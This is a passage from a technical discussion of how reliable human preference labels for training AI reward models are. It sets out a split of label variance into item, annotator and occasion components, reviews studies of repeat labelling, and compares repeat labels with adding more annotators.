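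*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training automated raters to match the spread of human preferences, starts from the same kind of annotator-specific probability. It describes a special case in which each annotator has a fixed judgement of each item, so π_ia is always 0 or 1 and occasion variance is zero. Outside this case, an annotator's labels vary even though their underlying preference stays the same.

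A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). The law of total variance splits this into the variance of group averages and the average variance within groups. Applying it to items, and then to annotators within items, gives three parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of π_i across items + average variance of π_ia within an item + average of π_ia(1 − π_ia)

The variance components are σ²_i for items, σ²_a for annotators and σ²_o for occasions. An annotator with a π_ia of 0.9 contributes 0.09 to the occasion variance, and one who is completely undecided, with a π_ia of 0.5, contributes the maximum of 0.25.

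Now consider what happens when an annotator labels an item twice. They choose A both times with probability π_ia² and B both times with probability (1 − π_ia)². These add up to 1 − 2π_ia(1 − π_ia). Averaging over annotators and items gives:

self-agreement = 1 − 2σ²_o

For two different annotators drawn at random, each has a chance π_i of choosing A before we know who they are. They agree with probability 1 − 2π_i(1 − π_i). The average of π_i(1 − π_i) is all the variance within items, σ²_a + σ²_o, so:

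between-annotator agreement = 1 − 2(σ²_a + σ²_o)

Rearranging gives the estimates:

σ²_o = (1 − self-agreement) / 2

σ²_a + σ²_o = (1 − between-annotator agreement) / 2

σ²_i = p(1 − p) − (σ²_a + σ²_o)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that σ²_a is half the gap between the two agreement rates.

Suppose annotators repeat their own label on another day 80% of the time, two annotators agree 70% of the time, and A and B win equally often. Occasion variance is half the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves, or 0.20/2 = 0.10. Annotator and occasion variance together are half the rate at which two annotators disagree, or 0.30/2 = 0.15, so annotator variance is 0.05. Total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.10 for items. A single label therefore has a reliability coefficient of 0.10/0.25 = 0.40.

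In a balanced design, analysis of variance on the 0s and 1s gives exactly the same σ²_a and σ²_o as the agreement rates do, if between-annotator agreement includes every pairing of one annotator's labels with another's. This is because σ²_o is half the average squared difference between two labels from the same annotator, and σ²_a + σ²_o is half the average squared difference between labels from two different annotators. With 0s and 1s, the average squared difference is the disagreement rate.

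Item variance also depends on how a project decides which response is A. If it assigns the letters at random for each item, p is close to 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. If A is always the response from system X, and X wins 70% of the time, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With the same agreement rates, σ²_i falls from 0.10 to 0.06. It falls by 0.2² = 0.04 because X's 20-point advantage over an even split is now part of the mean. Random letters suit a reward model that has to learn which response is better in every pair, while fixed letters suit a study of where X does unusually well or badly against one rival. Either way, each response must keep its letter in the data for all annotators and repeats, even though its position on the screen changes.

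σ²_a is estimated from the difference between two rates, so it's less certain than either. If each rate has a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, the difference has a margin of about 3.5 points. In the 80% and 70% example, σ²_a could then be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.07. In practice the errors are related, because both rates come from the same items, so researchers should bootstrap the difference itself.

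### When the agreement formulas fail

The derivation assumes that repeats are independent, that annotators are a random draw, and that nobody can call a tie.

Repeats are independent if an annotator's second label depends on π_ia and not on their first label. When annotators remember their earlier answers, some occasion variance is counted as annotator variance, while real changes of preference between sessions add to σ²_o.

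Labels from different annotators must also be independent. If annotators confer, they may agree with each other more often than with their own later labels. Under the model, this can happen only through sampling error, because σ²_a is a variance and can't be negative. With 80% self-agreement and 85% between-annotator agreement, its estimate would be −0.025. A negative estimate could also mean that annotators shared answers, their preferences drifted, or the project chose harder items for the repeats. Both rates should come from the same random sample of items, or from samples weighted to match.

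Random assignment of annotators matters just as much. Suppose a project draws on two equally large groups of people. On a typical item, everyone in one group prefers A with probability 0.9, and everyone in the other with probability 0.3. If annotators are assigned at random, the average preference is 0.6, so two annotators agree 52% of the time. Self-agreement is 82% in one group and 58% in the other, or 70% on average, so σ²_o is 0.15 and σ²_a is 0.09. Now suppose the project sends each item to only one group, perhaps because the groups work in different time zones. Two annotators on the same item then have the same probability of preferring A, so they agree 70% of the time on average, and the formulas give an annotator variance of zero. The groups still differ as much as before, but the 0.09 is now counted as item variance, which raises the coefficient.

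Annotators who return for the second session may also differ from those who don't. If half of a workforce has 95% self-agreement and the other half 65%, the average is 80% and σ²_o is 0.10. If only the consistent half returns, the estimate of σ²_o falls to 0.025, and σ²_a appears to be 0.125 instead of 0.05. Real workforces probably don't split into two distinct groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found a continuous spread in how much people's ratings varied within a theme, rather than separate groups of good and bad annotators. This suggests that σ²_o is an average over people who differ considerably, although the paper's measure isn't based on repeat labels.

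When labels include ties, the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the variance, because a change from A to a tie is smaller than a change from A to B. One solution is to code A as 1, B as 0 and a tie as 0.5, then estimate σ²_o as half the average squared difference between an annotator's repeated labels. Suppose annotators repeat their label 80% of the time, move between a tie and a choice 15% of the time, and switch sides 5% of the time. The average squared difference is 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.0875, so σ²_o is about 0.044. Treating every change as a full disagreement would give 0.10. Ties also reduce the total variance, which is 0.20 instead of 0.25 if 20% of labels are ties and the rest divide evenly between A and B.

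Dropping ties is worse because it removes the comparisons that annotators find hardest and makes the rest look typical. Forcing a choice keeps those comparisons, but annotators with no preference will pick more or less at random, which adds to σ²_o. For scales with more options, such as "much better" and "slightly better", researchers can number the options and use the mean squares. This assumes that the steps between options are equal, but Stanford AIMS Lab considers it usually defensible with five or more roughly evenly spaced categories.

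### The latent-scale alternative

Many researchers would instead analyse A-or-B choices with a logistic mixed model. It places the item and annotator effects on the scale of log-odds:

log(π_ia / (1 − π_ia)) = μ + u_i + v_ia

Here u_i is the item effect, with variance τ²_i, and v_ia is the annotator's departure from it, with variance τ²_a. The model assumes both are normally distributed. The model resembles the one developers usually use to train reward models, in which the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between two unobserved rewards (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the mixed model, μ + u_i is that difference for a typical annotator, and v_ia adjusts it for one person.

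Another way to picture the model is that an annotator has some strength of preference each time they label an item. It equals μ + u_i + v_ia plus a random disturbance, and they choose A whenever the result is above zero. Nobody observes this strength, so it has no natural unit. The logistic distribution supplies one by giving the disturbance a variance of 3.14²/3, or about 3.29. The item share on this latent scale is then:

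τ²_i / (τ²_i + τ²_a + 3.29)

The latent shares differ from the observed ones, even for the same labels. The conversion is simplest if the disturbance is normal instead of logistic (a probit model) and the sides are balanced. The latent correlation between two labels is then the sine of 180° × (agreement − 0.5). For 80% self-agreement that's sin 54°, or 0.81, and for 70% between-annotator agreement it's sin 36°, or 0.59. The shares are:

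| Source | Observed scale | Latent scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Item | 40% | 59% |
| Annotator | 20% | 22% |
| Occasion | 40% | 19% |

The logistic version comes within about two points of these latent shares.

The scales differ because a label records only which side of zero the preference fell on. A narrow preference and an overwhelming one both become a 1, and the lost information shows up as extra randomness in the labels. With the same data, occasion variance could be twice annotator variance on one scale and slightly smaller than annotator variance on the other, and both results would be correct. Stanford AIMS Lab also defines an "idealized reliability" for when we could observe the log-odds directly. It leaves the random disturbance out of the total, so the item share in this example would be 0.59/0.81, or 73%.

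The observed scale is the right one for votes, win rates and averages of 0s and 1s, and for planning how many labels to buy. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a study of diabetes care in British general practices, advises against using the latent correlation directly in sample-size calculations for clinical trials, even though some statistics packages report it by default after fitting a logistic model. The earlier formula for the number of independent repeats in a session also needs an observed-scale correlation.

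The latent model is more useful than the agreement formulas when the data are irregular or when researchers want to adjust for response order, session length or a change in the guidelines. It can also include annotators who label many items. But it needs more assumptions, whereas the formulas don't require preferences to have any particular distribution. Two binary labels per person are too few to check whether v_ia is normal. Chew and colleagues, who fitted logistic mixed models to labels for natural-language inference, warn that sparse data can confound the components and push some estimates to the edge of their range. They also suggest models that let within-person variability differ between annotators, which would suit a workforce where some people are much more consistent than others.

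### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that lies between groups, and it equals the correlation between two labels from the same group. Grouping labels by item gives the generalizability coefficient for a single label. Grouping them by annotator and item gives (σ²_i + σ²_a) divided by the total variance, which is the correlation between two labels that the same annotator gives the same item. In the invented graded study, these two coefficients are 0.30 and 0.60.

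For binary choices, the definition of kappa shows why it equals the coefficient. Kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement. If all annotators come from one pool, two unrelated labels agree by chance with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). Observed agreement between annotators is 1 − 2(σ²_a + σ²_o). Substituting both gives:

kappa between annotators = σ²_i / p(1 − p)

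Calculating kappa from self-agreement instead of between-annotator agreement gives the intraclass correlation for repeats. In the example with 80% self-agreement and 70% between-annotator agreement, chance agreement is 50%, so the two kappas are (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60 and (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. The variance shares are therefore 0.40 for items, 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for annotators and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for occasions. This works even when one side wins more often, so a reader can calculate all three shares from a paper that reports both kappas for the same items.

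This derivation matches Scott's pi, the version of kappa that calculates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels. Cohen's kappa instead uses each annotator's own rate of choosing A. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows that these and two other coefficients are both chance-corrected measures of agreement and intraclass correlations, but for different analysis-of-variance models. In large samples they become equivalent under the model in *Ramifications of a population model for κ as a coefficient of reliability* (Kraemer, 1979), which defines kappa as a property of a population instead of a calculation on a table. For graded scores, the appropriate version is kappa with quadratic weights, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size and estimates the intraclass correlation.

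Kappa can be low even when annotators are careful. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that the same amount of error lowers reliability more when the items being measured are alike. If the invented graded study had compared only good responses, with an item variance of 0.10 instead of 0.30, the coefficient would have dropped from 0.30 to 0.125 with no change in how people labelled. Kappa also falls when one side wins most of the time. If the latent shares in the table above stayed the same but A won 90% of labels, the kappa between annotators would fall from 0.40 to about 0.31.

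The latent shares aren't affected by the win rate, which is one reason some researchers calculate agreement from a fitted model. *How do clinicians rate patient's performance status using the ECOG performance scale* did this for a large group of cancer clinicians who judged how well patients could function. This method makes results easier to compare across datasets, but it doesn't help the labels in the lopsided dataset distinguish its items.

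### What a dataset paper should report

The most useful thing to publish is the individual labels, with an anonymous identifier for each annotator and the time of each label. Readers can then fit whichever model they need. Where privacy or cost rules this out, a few numbers are enough to reconstruct the split. For graded scores, those are the three mean squares and their degrees of freedom, or the variance components with standard errors if the data are unbalanced. For A-or-B choices, they are:

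- the number of repeats and how many matched the annotator's original label
- the number of between-annotator pairs on the same items and how many matched
- the share of labels for A and how the project assigned the letters
- the rule for ties, with a table of first labels against second labels if annotators could use them

It is better to report counts than rounded percentages, because rounding both agreement rates to whole percentages can change the estimate of σ²_a by up to 0.005, a tenth of its value in the 80% and 70% example. Papers should report negative estimates as calculated, even if they use zero afterwards, so that anyone who combines several studies can avoid the upward bias from replacing negative values with zero.

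A percentage of variance should be reported with the total it is taken from. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, annotator identity accounts for 29.1% of the variance from random sources but 22.1% of the total that also includes differences between systems. The name of a coefficient can be ambiguous too. *Same Text, Different Numbers* reports a "generalizability coefficient" that counts overall differences in level between its raters as error. For a crossed design like that one, the term in NCME's module would be an index of dependability, because a generalizability coefficient excludes those differences from error. A paper should therefore state its formula, the scale it used and the model it actually fitted. *The Dice Roll Method* reports its fitted model well. It describes a design with prompts, repetitions and models, then states that its reported components come from a simpler model with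 only one random effect.

Readers also need to know how the project chose the repeated items and annotators, how long it waited, and whether it randomised the response order again. All of this fits in a short paragraph. For the 80% and 70% example, it might read:

> Three annotators, assigned at random, labelled each of 500 randomly chosen items. Two of the three labelled the item again one to four weeks later, with the response order randomised each time. Annotators matched their own first label in 800 of 1,000 repeats. Different annotators' first labels matched in 1,050 of 1,500 pairs. We assigned the letters A and B to the responses at random, and A received 50% of labels. Annotators could not choose a tie.

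## What repeated labelling has found so far

Very few preference datasets include repeat judgements of an item by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack repeated items, because projects rarely ask the same person to rate an output again. Chew and colleagues give a similar reason for testing their statistical framework on a single dataset. The evidence therefore comes from a few small studies. Most of them use a substitute for a fresh second label, such as the person's label on a similar prompt or their verdict on their own earlier reasoning.

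### The same pairs after three days

The cleanest repeat judgments come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history. The same language model answered each query twice, once with access to nine entries from the participant's personal profile and once without them. Participants chose between the two responses, and three days later ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

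| First judgement | Same side on the repeat | Rate | 95% interval if repeats were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The real intervals are wider because the repeats come from only ten people, and some people are more consistent than others. If the correlation between one person's repeats were 0.1, the overall interval would run from about 53% to 80%.

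The 75 pairs aren't a random sample either. They leave out pairs that participants first judged to be ties, which account for 18% of judgements in the full dataset, and they include too many strong preferences. "Much better" judgements make up 61% of the repeats. In the full dataset, the 291 "much better" judgements, which the paper keeps for its main tests, are only 43% of those that weren't ties. Weighting the self-agreement rates for strong and weaker preferences to match the full dataset would lower overall self-agreement from 68% to about 65%. A language model had also screened each participant's pairs for substantial differences between the responses. Ordinary preference pairs are often closer, so they could well produce less self-agreement.

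If every change was a switch from one response to the other, an agreement rate of 68% implies an occasion variance of 0.16. But participants could also answer "about the same", and moving to or from that answer counts as a change here. If all 24 changes were moves to a tie, coded as halfway between the responses, the occasion variance would be only 0.04. A table of first answers against second answers would show where the variance lies between these two values.

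Annotator variance can't be estimated from this design because each participant judged only their own queries. No item has labels from two people, so stable differences between annotators can't be separated from differences between items.

The paper drops the "slightly better" judgements from its main tests because of their low consistency. That removes more than half of the judgements that weren't ties, based on 29 repeats. The consistency rates for weak and strong preferences differ by 15 percentage points, with a margin of about 22, so the difference could be chance. Still, it would be surprising if weak preferences were as stable as strong ones.

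The 73.9% figure is not necessarily a ceiling for models that predict these preferences, because a prediction can match a person's labels more often than those labels match each other. Someone who chooses A 85% of the time repeats their own choice about 74% of the time, while a model that always predicts A for them is right 85% of the time. The ceiling would be 74% only if people were completely certain about some pairs and completely undecided about the rest. For A-or-B choices, it therefore lies somewhere between 74% and 85%. The paper's own reward model reached 72.8% on the clear preferences, which would leave almost no room for improvement if the ceiling were 74%.

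### Similar prompts instead of repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for annotators who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored responses from various language models, and in PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to convert each prompt into a vector, then paired prompts whose vectors had a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction) of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts within an annotator's scores.

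By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Across individual annotators, the median inconsistency rate was 36.7% in PluriHarms, close to the overall share, but 56.4% in PRISM, almost three times the overall share.

Both PRISM figures could be right if a few very consistent people had supplied most of the pairs. But the paper also gives an average difference of 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 683 pairs. About 80% of those pairs differ by less than 15 points, so the other 136 would have to differ by at least 59 points on average for the overall mean to reach 23.7. The 44 of them that the researchers examined individually differ by 35 points.

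The median and the average probably come from a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, described in an appendix. With the same similarity cut-off, 54.9% of these pairs are inconsistent. The rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the cut-off is 0.60 or 1.00, so prompt similarity makes hardly any difference. Many of the pairs are probably scores for different models' responses to a single prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. The 56.4% is therefore poor evidence that the typical annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time.

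The 19.9% figure has a milder version of the same problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 have identical prompts but only 65 have identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have liked one response more than the other.

### Identical exchanges with different scores

In PRISM, 44 cases remain when the prompt, response and model must all match. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rest of the conversation may have differed, so this is either a real repeat or close to one.

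The 44 cases give no rate of inconsistency, because the search kept only those with a difference of at least 15 points. Finding 44 large changes would be alarming if annotators had scored 50 identical exchanges twice, but much less so if they had scored 500. The published counts allow only a lower limit. At most 547 consistent pairs could also be identical repeats, so if the 683 pairs include every identical repeat, at least 44 in 591, or 7%, changed by 15 points or more.

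Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences that the annotator constructed on the spot. Four looked like confusion about the task. In one of these, a response that only repeated the user's words received scores of 47 and 1. The remaining case looked like a real but unsettled preference.

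The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. This result partly reflects their method, because they based the classification in part on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores. The distinction doesn't matter for a reliability estimate, since both add to occasion variance.

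### When a different rating is the right one

PluriHarms contains no identical repeats. Its 673 observations come from 100 annotators and seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected annotators to rate the two prompts differently. For example, both prompts in one pair are about tormenting a cat, but one asks for more graphic detail. These four pairs account for 392 observations, and in about 106 of them the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The headline count of 240 inconsistencies includes these expected differences.

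The other three pairs are more informative because the researchers judged the two prompts to be equivalent:

| Topic of the pair | Average harm ratings | Differ by 16–30 points | Differ by more than 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 17.6% | 24.2% |

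Across these pairs, 29% of the ratings differ by more than 15 points. Part of the reactor result is a shared reaction to wording, since annotators rated the first version almost 15 points more harmful on average. The nested model treats a shift that everyone shares as a difference between items, not as inconsistency. The app pair is better evidence of unstable judgement, because its averages are nearly equal but more than a third of annotators moved by over 15 points, up or down.

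Even so, some of those annotators may have had a stable reason for rating the two versions of the app question differently, since only one says that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses. Asking the same people to rate the same version again would show how much of the change in their ratings came from the wording.

### Objections to the inconsistency findings

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that collecting more labels would not average out the inconsistency in PluriHarms, because it leans in one direction. They split annotators by how much their ratings varied within themes of harm, using the ratio described earlier. The less variable half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between an annotator's variability and their average rating was −0.65. Filtering out the more variable annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

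Lenient annotators can score badly on this measure even if they never change their minds. Suppose half of all prompts are harmless and everyone rates them 10. In each harmful theme, a strict annotator rates all five prompts 90, and a lenient one rates the worst two 90 and the others 10. The strict annotator's ratings don't vary within the theme, so their ratio is 0, while the lenient annotator's is 1.5. Both might repeat every rating exactly, so the link between "inconsistency" and leniency could come from the measure itself. If the measure did capture inconsistency, the link would be a serious problem for averaging.

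In simulations with five annotators per prompt, drawing only from the less variable half of annotators changed 17 majority verdicts, and drawing only from the more variable half changed 11. These counts should be compared with the number changed by drawing from a random half, which would also change some close verdicts.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. This makes general carelessness, which better instructions or stricter screening could mostly fix, a less likely explanation. But someone can pass a check and still skim the next response, as seems to have happened with the score of 47 for a response that only echoed the user. They also found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little of the difference in variability, so a project probably can't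 screen out the more variable annotators in advance.

Some researchers would say that statistical models can already handle the problem with extra terms for each annotator and item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but they object that a model with a single kind of noise does not distinguish an answer with no preference behind it from an answer that depends on the wording. They want the two separated because a project should discard the first and could still learn from the second. This is a fair point about how to handle unreliable labels, but both approaches need repeat labels, since a richer model uses them to estimate its extra terms.

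To limit cost, they suggest repeating only a small subset of items. They leave open how common the problem is in other datasets and whether filtering annotators would improve a trained model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, which is the case in much ordinary preference labelling.

### Annotators who judged their own explanations

Chew and colleagues analysed *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that seems closer to a proper repeat. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The 500 items came from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. The four could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. In a second round, all four judged whether each explanation,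 including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. The rounds were at least a month apart, or two months according to Chew and colleagues.

Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. This isn't a self-agreement rate, because they didn't choose the labels a second time. Accepting an explanation is also easier than choosing the same label independently, and a majority of the other three annotators accepted 82.8% of the same explanations.

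Annotators' rejections of their own explanations don't reflect inconsistency alone, because the annotators had just read their colleagues' reasoning. One item paired a sentence that put the price of a newspaper preprint as low as 5 or 6 cents with a claim that preprints could cost as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction. After reading colleagues' explanations that the first sentence gave only a lower limit, the annotator rejected their own explanation, although two colleagues still accepted it. The annotator may have been persuaded rather than inconsistent.

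Chew and colleagues fitted logistic mixed models that predict whether a label was an error, under two definitions. By the consensus standard, a label is wrong if it differs from the one whose explanations received the most approval. By the personal standard, it's wrong if its own author later rejected the explanation. The variances, on the log-odds scale, are:

| Source | Consensus standard | Personal standard |
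|---|---:|---:|
| Document (the item) | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Labeler (the annotator) | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Trial | 0.05 | Not in the model |

The two trials behind the 0.05 for "trial" are two ways of scoring the same first-round label, so the figure does not measure occasion variance, although Chew and colleagues treat it as evidence of situational noise. The first trial counts a label as correct if it matches the consensus. The second reverses that result if the annotator later rejected their own explanation for the label, so a label that differs from the consensus then counts as correct. The two scores differ for only about 195 of the 1,907 labels in the analysis.

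The model has one random effect for each trial, so it can detect only a shift that affects a whole set of scores at once. The 0.05 therefore measures how much the overall error rate changes with the scoring rule. It does not measure whether a particular annotator would give the same label next week.

The unexplained logistic residual of 3.29 makes up 83% of the total latent variance under the consensus standard. It includes both disagreements about particular items and changes from one day to the next, which this dataset can't separate. The item variance of 0.55 describes how error-prone the items are, not which labels they should receive, so it isn't the σ²_i of a preference study.

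### Why the variances reverse

Under the personal standard, almost all the variance between items disappears and the annotators differ greatly. Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this dataset comes mainly from stable differences between people. Another of their models supports a narrower conclusion. It predicts whether a judge accepts an explanation, with separate effects for its writer and the judge. The variance is 1.16 between judges and 0.02 between writers, so the four people differed a lot in how readily they rejected explanations and hardly at all in how acceptable their own explanations were.

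Under the personal standard, the writer and the judge are the same person, so the 1.41 probably mostly reflects strictness in the second round. A strict judge would appear to make many personal errors even if their labels were perfectly stable. With only four annotators, the estimate also has a standard error of at least 80% of its value.

The effect of ambiguity also seems to reverse between the two standards. The odds of an error are about nine times as high for ambiguous items under the consensus standard, but about a third lower under the personal standard. Both results follow partly from the definition, which counts an item as ambiguous if annotators accepted explanations for more than one label. If an item has only one acceptable label, annotators can rarely depart from the consensus with a valid label. And when annotators uphold their own explanations for different labels, their approval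 helps to make the item ambiguous, so ambiguous items naturally have fewer rejections.

The reversal is still a useful warning for anyone comparing variance components across studies, because it came from changing the definition of error while the four people and their labels stayed the same.

### Swapped choices and changed questions

Annotators may not notice when someone misreports their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to compare pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Each person judged 20 pairs and explained some of their choices on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 trials (95% interval 86–94%),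 and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out.

Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. The experiment measured whether people noticed a swap, and nobody chose a second time. Someone who would pick the same response every time could still miss the swap, because the page showed only one response and no letter. Others may have noticed and said nothing. About 40% of participants showed some awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justified the swapped response with details from the one they had chosen.

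If people often can't tell a few seconds later that they are looking at the response they rejected, exact memories of earlier choices may be a smaller problem for repeat labelling than researchers fear. This is only suggestive, because seeing both responses again could remind people of their choice. Researchers collecting repeat labels should also avoid swaps in the first session, since these could affect the second label. Wu cites earlier experiments with photographs of faces in which false feedback about a choice changed what people chose later.

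Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, and Wu links this to the possibility that many labels are unstable. This is agreement between different people, so it gives only the sum of annotator and occasion variance. That sum is about 0.22 out of a total variance of 0.25 if letters are assigned at random.

Wu also reversed some labels before training reward models. Reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Real inconsistency is probably also concentrated in close pairs, as the 58.6% for "slightly better" suggests. But undecided annotators split their labels between the two responses rather than reversing every label, so the experiment adds more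 error than ordinary occasion variance would.

A second round of labelling measures consistency only if the question stays the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of responses, first overall and later for meaning and form separately. One pair received 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Both aspects contributed to the overall ratings, with partial correlations of 0.71 for meaning and 0.33 for form. An annotator who thought mainly about meaning on one day and form on another could therefore change an overall rating without changing their view of either. Broad preference questions also let annotators shift their focus in this way, which may cause some occasion variance.

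### A rough split from one set of annotators

Markiewicz and colleagues come closest to reporting both agreement rates in their work on techniques of social influence, although their annotators weren't expressing preferences. They found self-agreement of 0.442 and between-annotator agreement of about 0.32. If we treat these as chance-corrected coefficients on the same scale, the texts account for about 32% of the variance in a single label, stable differences between annotators for 12% and occasions for 56%.

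This split is approximate because the annotators could mark several techniques in one text, so the coefficients aren't exact variance shares, and because the two rates may not cover exactly the same texts. Some of the 56% may also reflect learning between the rounds. If removing the changes due to learning raised self-agreement to 0.60, the annotators' share would be 28% and the occasions' share 40%.

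## Choosing between repeat labels and more annotators

A project that can afford four labels per item could ask four people once each, two people twice, or one person on four separate days. The best choice depends on what the labels are for. Here the target is an item's average preference across the population the annotators come from, so annotator and occasion variance both count as error.

### The coefficient for averaged labels

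Suppose n_a annotators each label an item on n_o occasions, and the project averages all the labels. One annotator's average differs from the population's because of stable disagreement, with variance σ²_a, and because of leftover inconsistency, with variance σ²_o/n_o. Averaging over n_a independent annotators divides both variances by n_a. The generalizability coefficient for the averaged label is therefore:

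Eρ² = σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_a/n_a + σ²_o/(n_a·n_o))

In the earlier example with 80% self-agreement and 70% between-annotator agreement, the components were 0.10 for items, 0.05 for annotators and 0.10 for occasions. They give:

| Annotators | Labels from each | Total labels | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.075 | 0.57 |
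| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.038 | 0.73 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | 0.050 | 0.67 |

In the example, four labels from one person are only as reliable as one label from each of two people. Repeat labels shrink the occasion term, σ²_o, but not the annotator term, σ²_a, so one annotator's coefficient can never exceed σ²_i/(σ²_i + σ²_a). This ceiling is 0.67 in the example, and three people reach it with one label each.

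In general, t labels from one person are worth this many labels from different people:

T = (σ²_a + σ²_o) / (σ²_a + σ²_o/t)

As t grows, T approaches 1 + σ²_o/σ²_a. Repeats are therefore most useful when annotators agree with each other on average but each annotator's labels vary a lot from one occasion to the next.

Replacing annotators with repeat labels quickly raises the total number of labels needed to reach a target of 0.80. Six annotators reach it with one label each. Four annotators need two labels each, or eight in total, and three need four each, or 12. Two annotators can approach 0.80 but never reach it, however often they label the item.

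### Why new annotators are never worse for the same number of labels

Let N be the total number of labels for an item, so that N = n_a·n_o. The error variance becomes:

σ²_a/n_a + σ²_o/N

When N is fixed, the occasion term is the same for every design. The annotator term falls as n_a rises, and n_a is largest when N different people give one label each. That design is therefore better than any other unless σ²_a is zero, in which case all designs are equally good.

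Weighting the labels unequally doesn't change this result. If the weights on an item's N labels add up to 1, the occasion error variance is σ²_o times the sum of the squared weights, which is at least σ²_o/N. The annotator error variance is σ²_a times the sum of the annotators' squared total weights, which is at least σ²_a/n_a, where n_a is the number of annotators. Since n_a can't exceed N, this is at least σ²_a/N. One equally weighted label from each of N people reaches both minimums.

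Biologists face the same problem when they divide measurements between animals and cells. *Replication* (2014), a column in *Nature Methods*, discusses how to allocate them, and course notes by statOmics reproduce a simulation with 48 measurements. The variances for animals, cells and measurement error are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.5. By the formula in the notes, the average has a variance of 1.05 when 48 cells from one animal are each measured once. Measuring one cell from each of 48 animals reduces it to 0.07, even though animals vary less than cells.

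The proof assumes that new annotators come from the target population and are as careful as the existing ones. If the fourth available annotator doesn't understand the subject, a second label from the third may well be better. The proof also compares only designs with the same number of labels, but the number of labels isn't always the main constraint on the budget.

One practical advantage of using new annotators is that the prediction doesn't require separate estimates of σ²_a and σ²_o. With one label each from k people, the error is (σ²_a + σ²_o)/k, and the coefficient reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula from classical test theory:

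reliability of k labels = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For *ReFigBench*, the earlier rough estimate of r, the reliability of a single label, was 0.18. Three to five labels per item, the usual number in evaluations, would raise reliability to between 0.40 and 0.52, and reaching 0.80 would take 19 annotators. These figures are discouraging, but calculating them requires only the ordinary between-annotator agreement rate.

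The same formula overstates the reliability of repeat labels. With r = 0.40 and k = 4, it gives 0.73, but four labels from one annotator have a coefficient of only 0.57. The coefficient for repeats is also less certain, because it depends on how the 0.15 of error divides between annotators and occasions. Four labels from one annotator would give 0.63 if σ²_a were 0.03, and 0.53 if it were 0.07. Four annotators would give 0.73 in both cases.

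### When a second label is worth its cost

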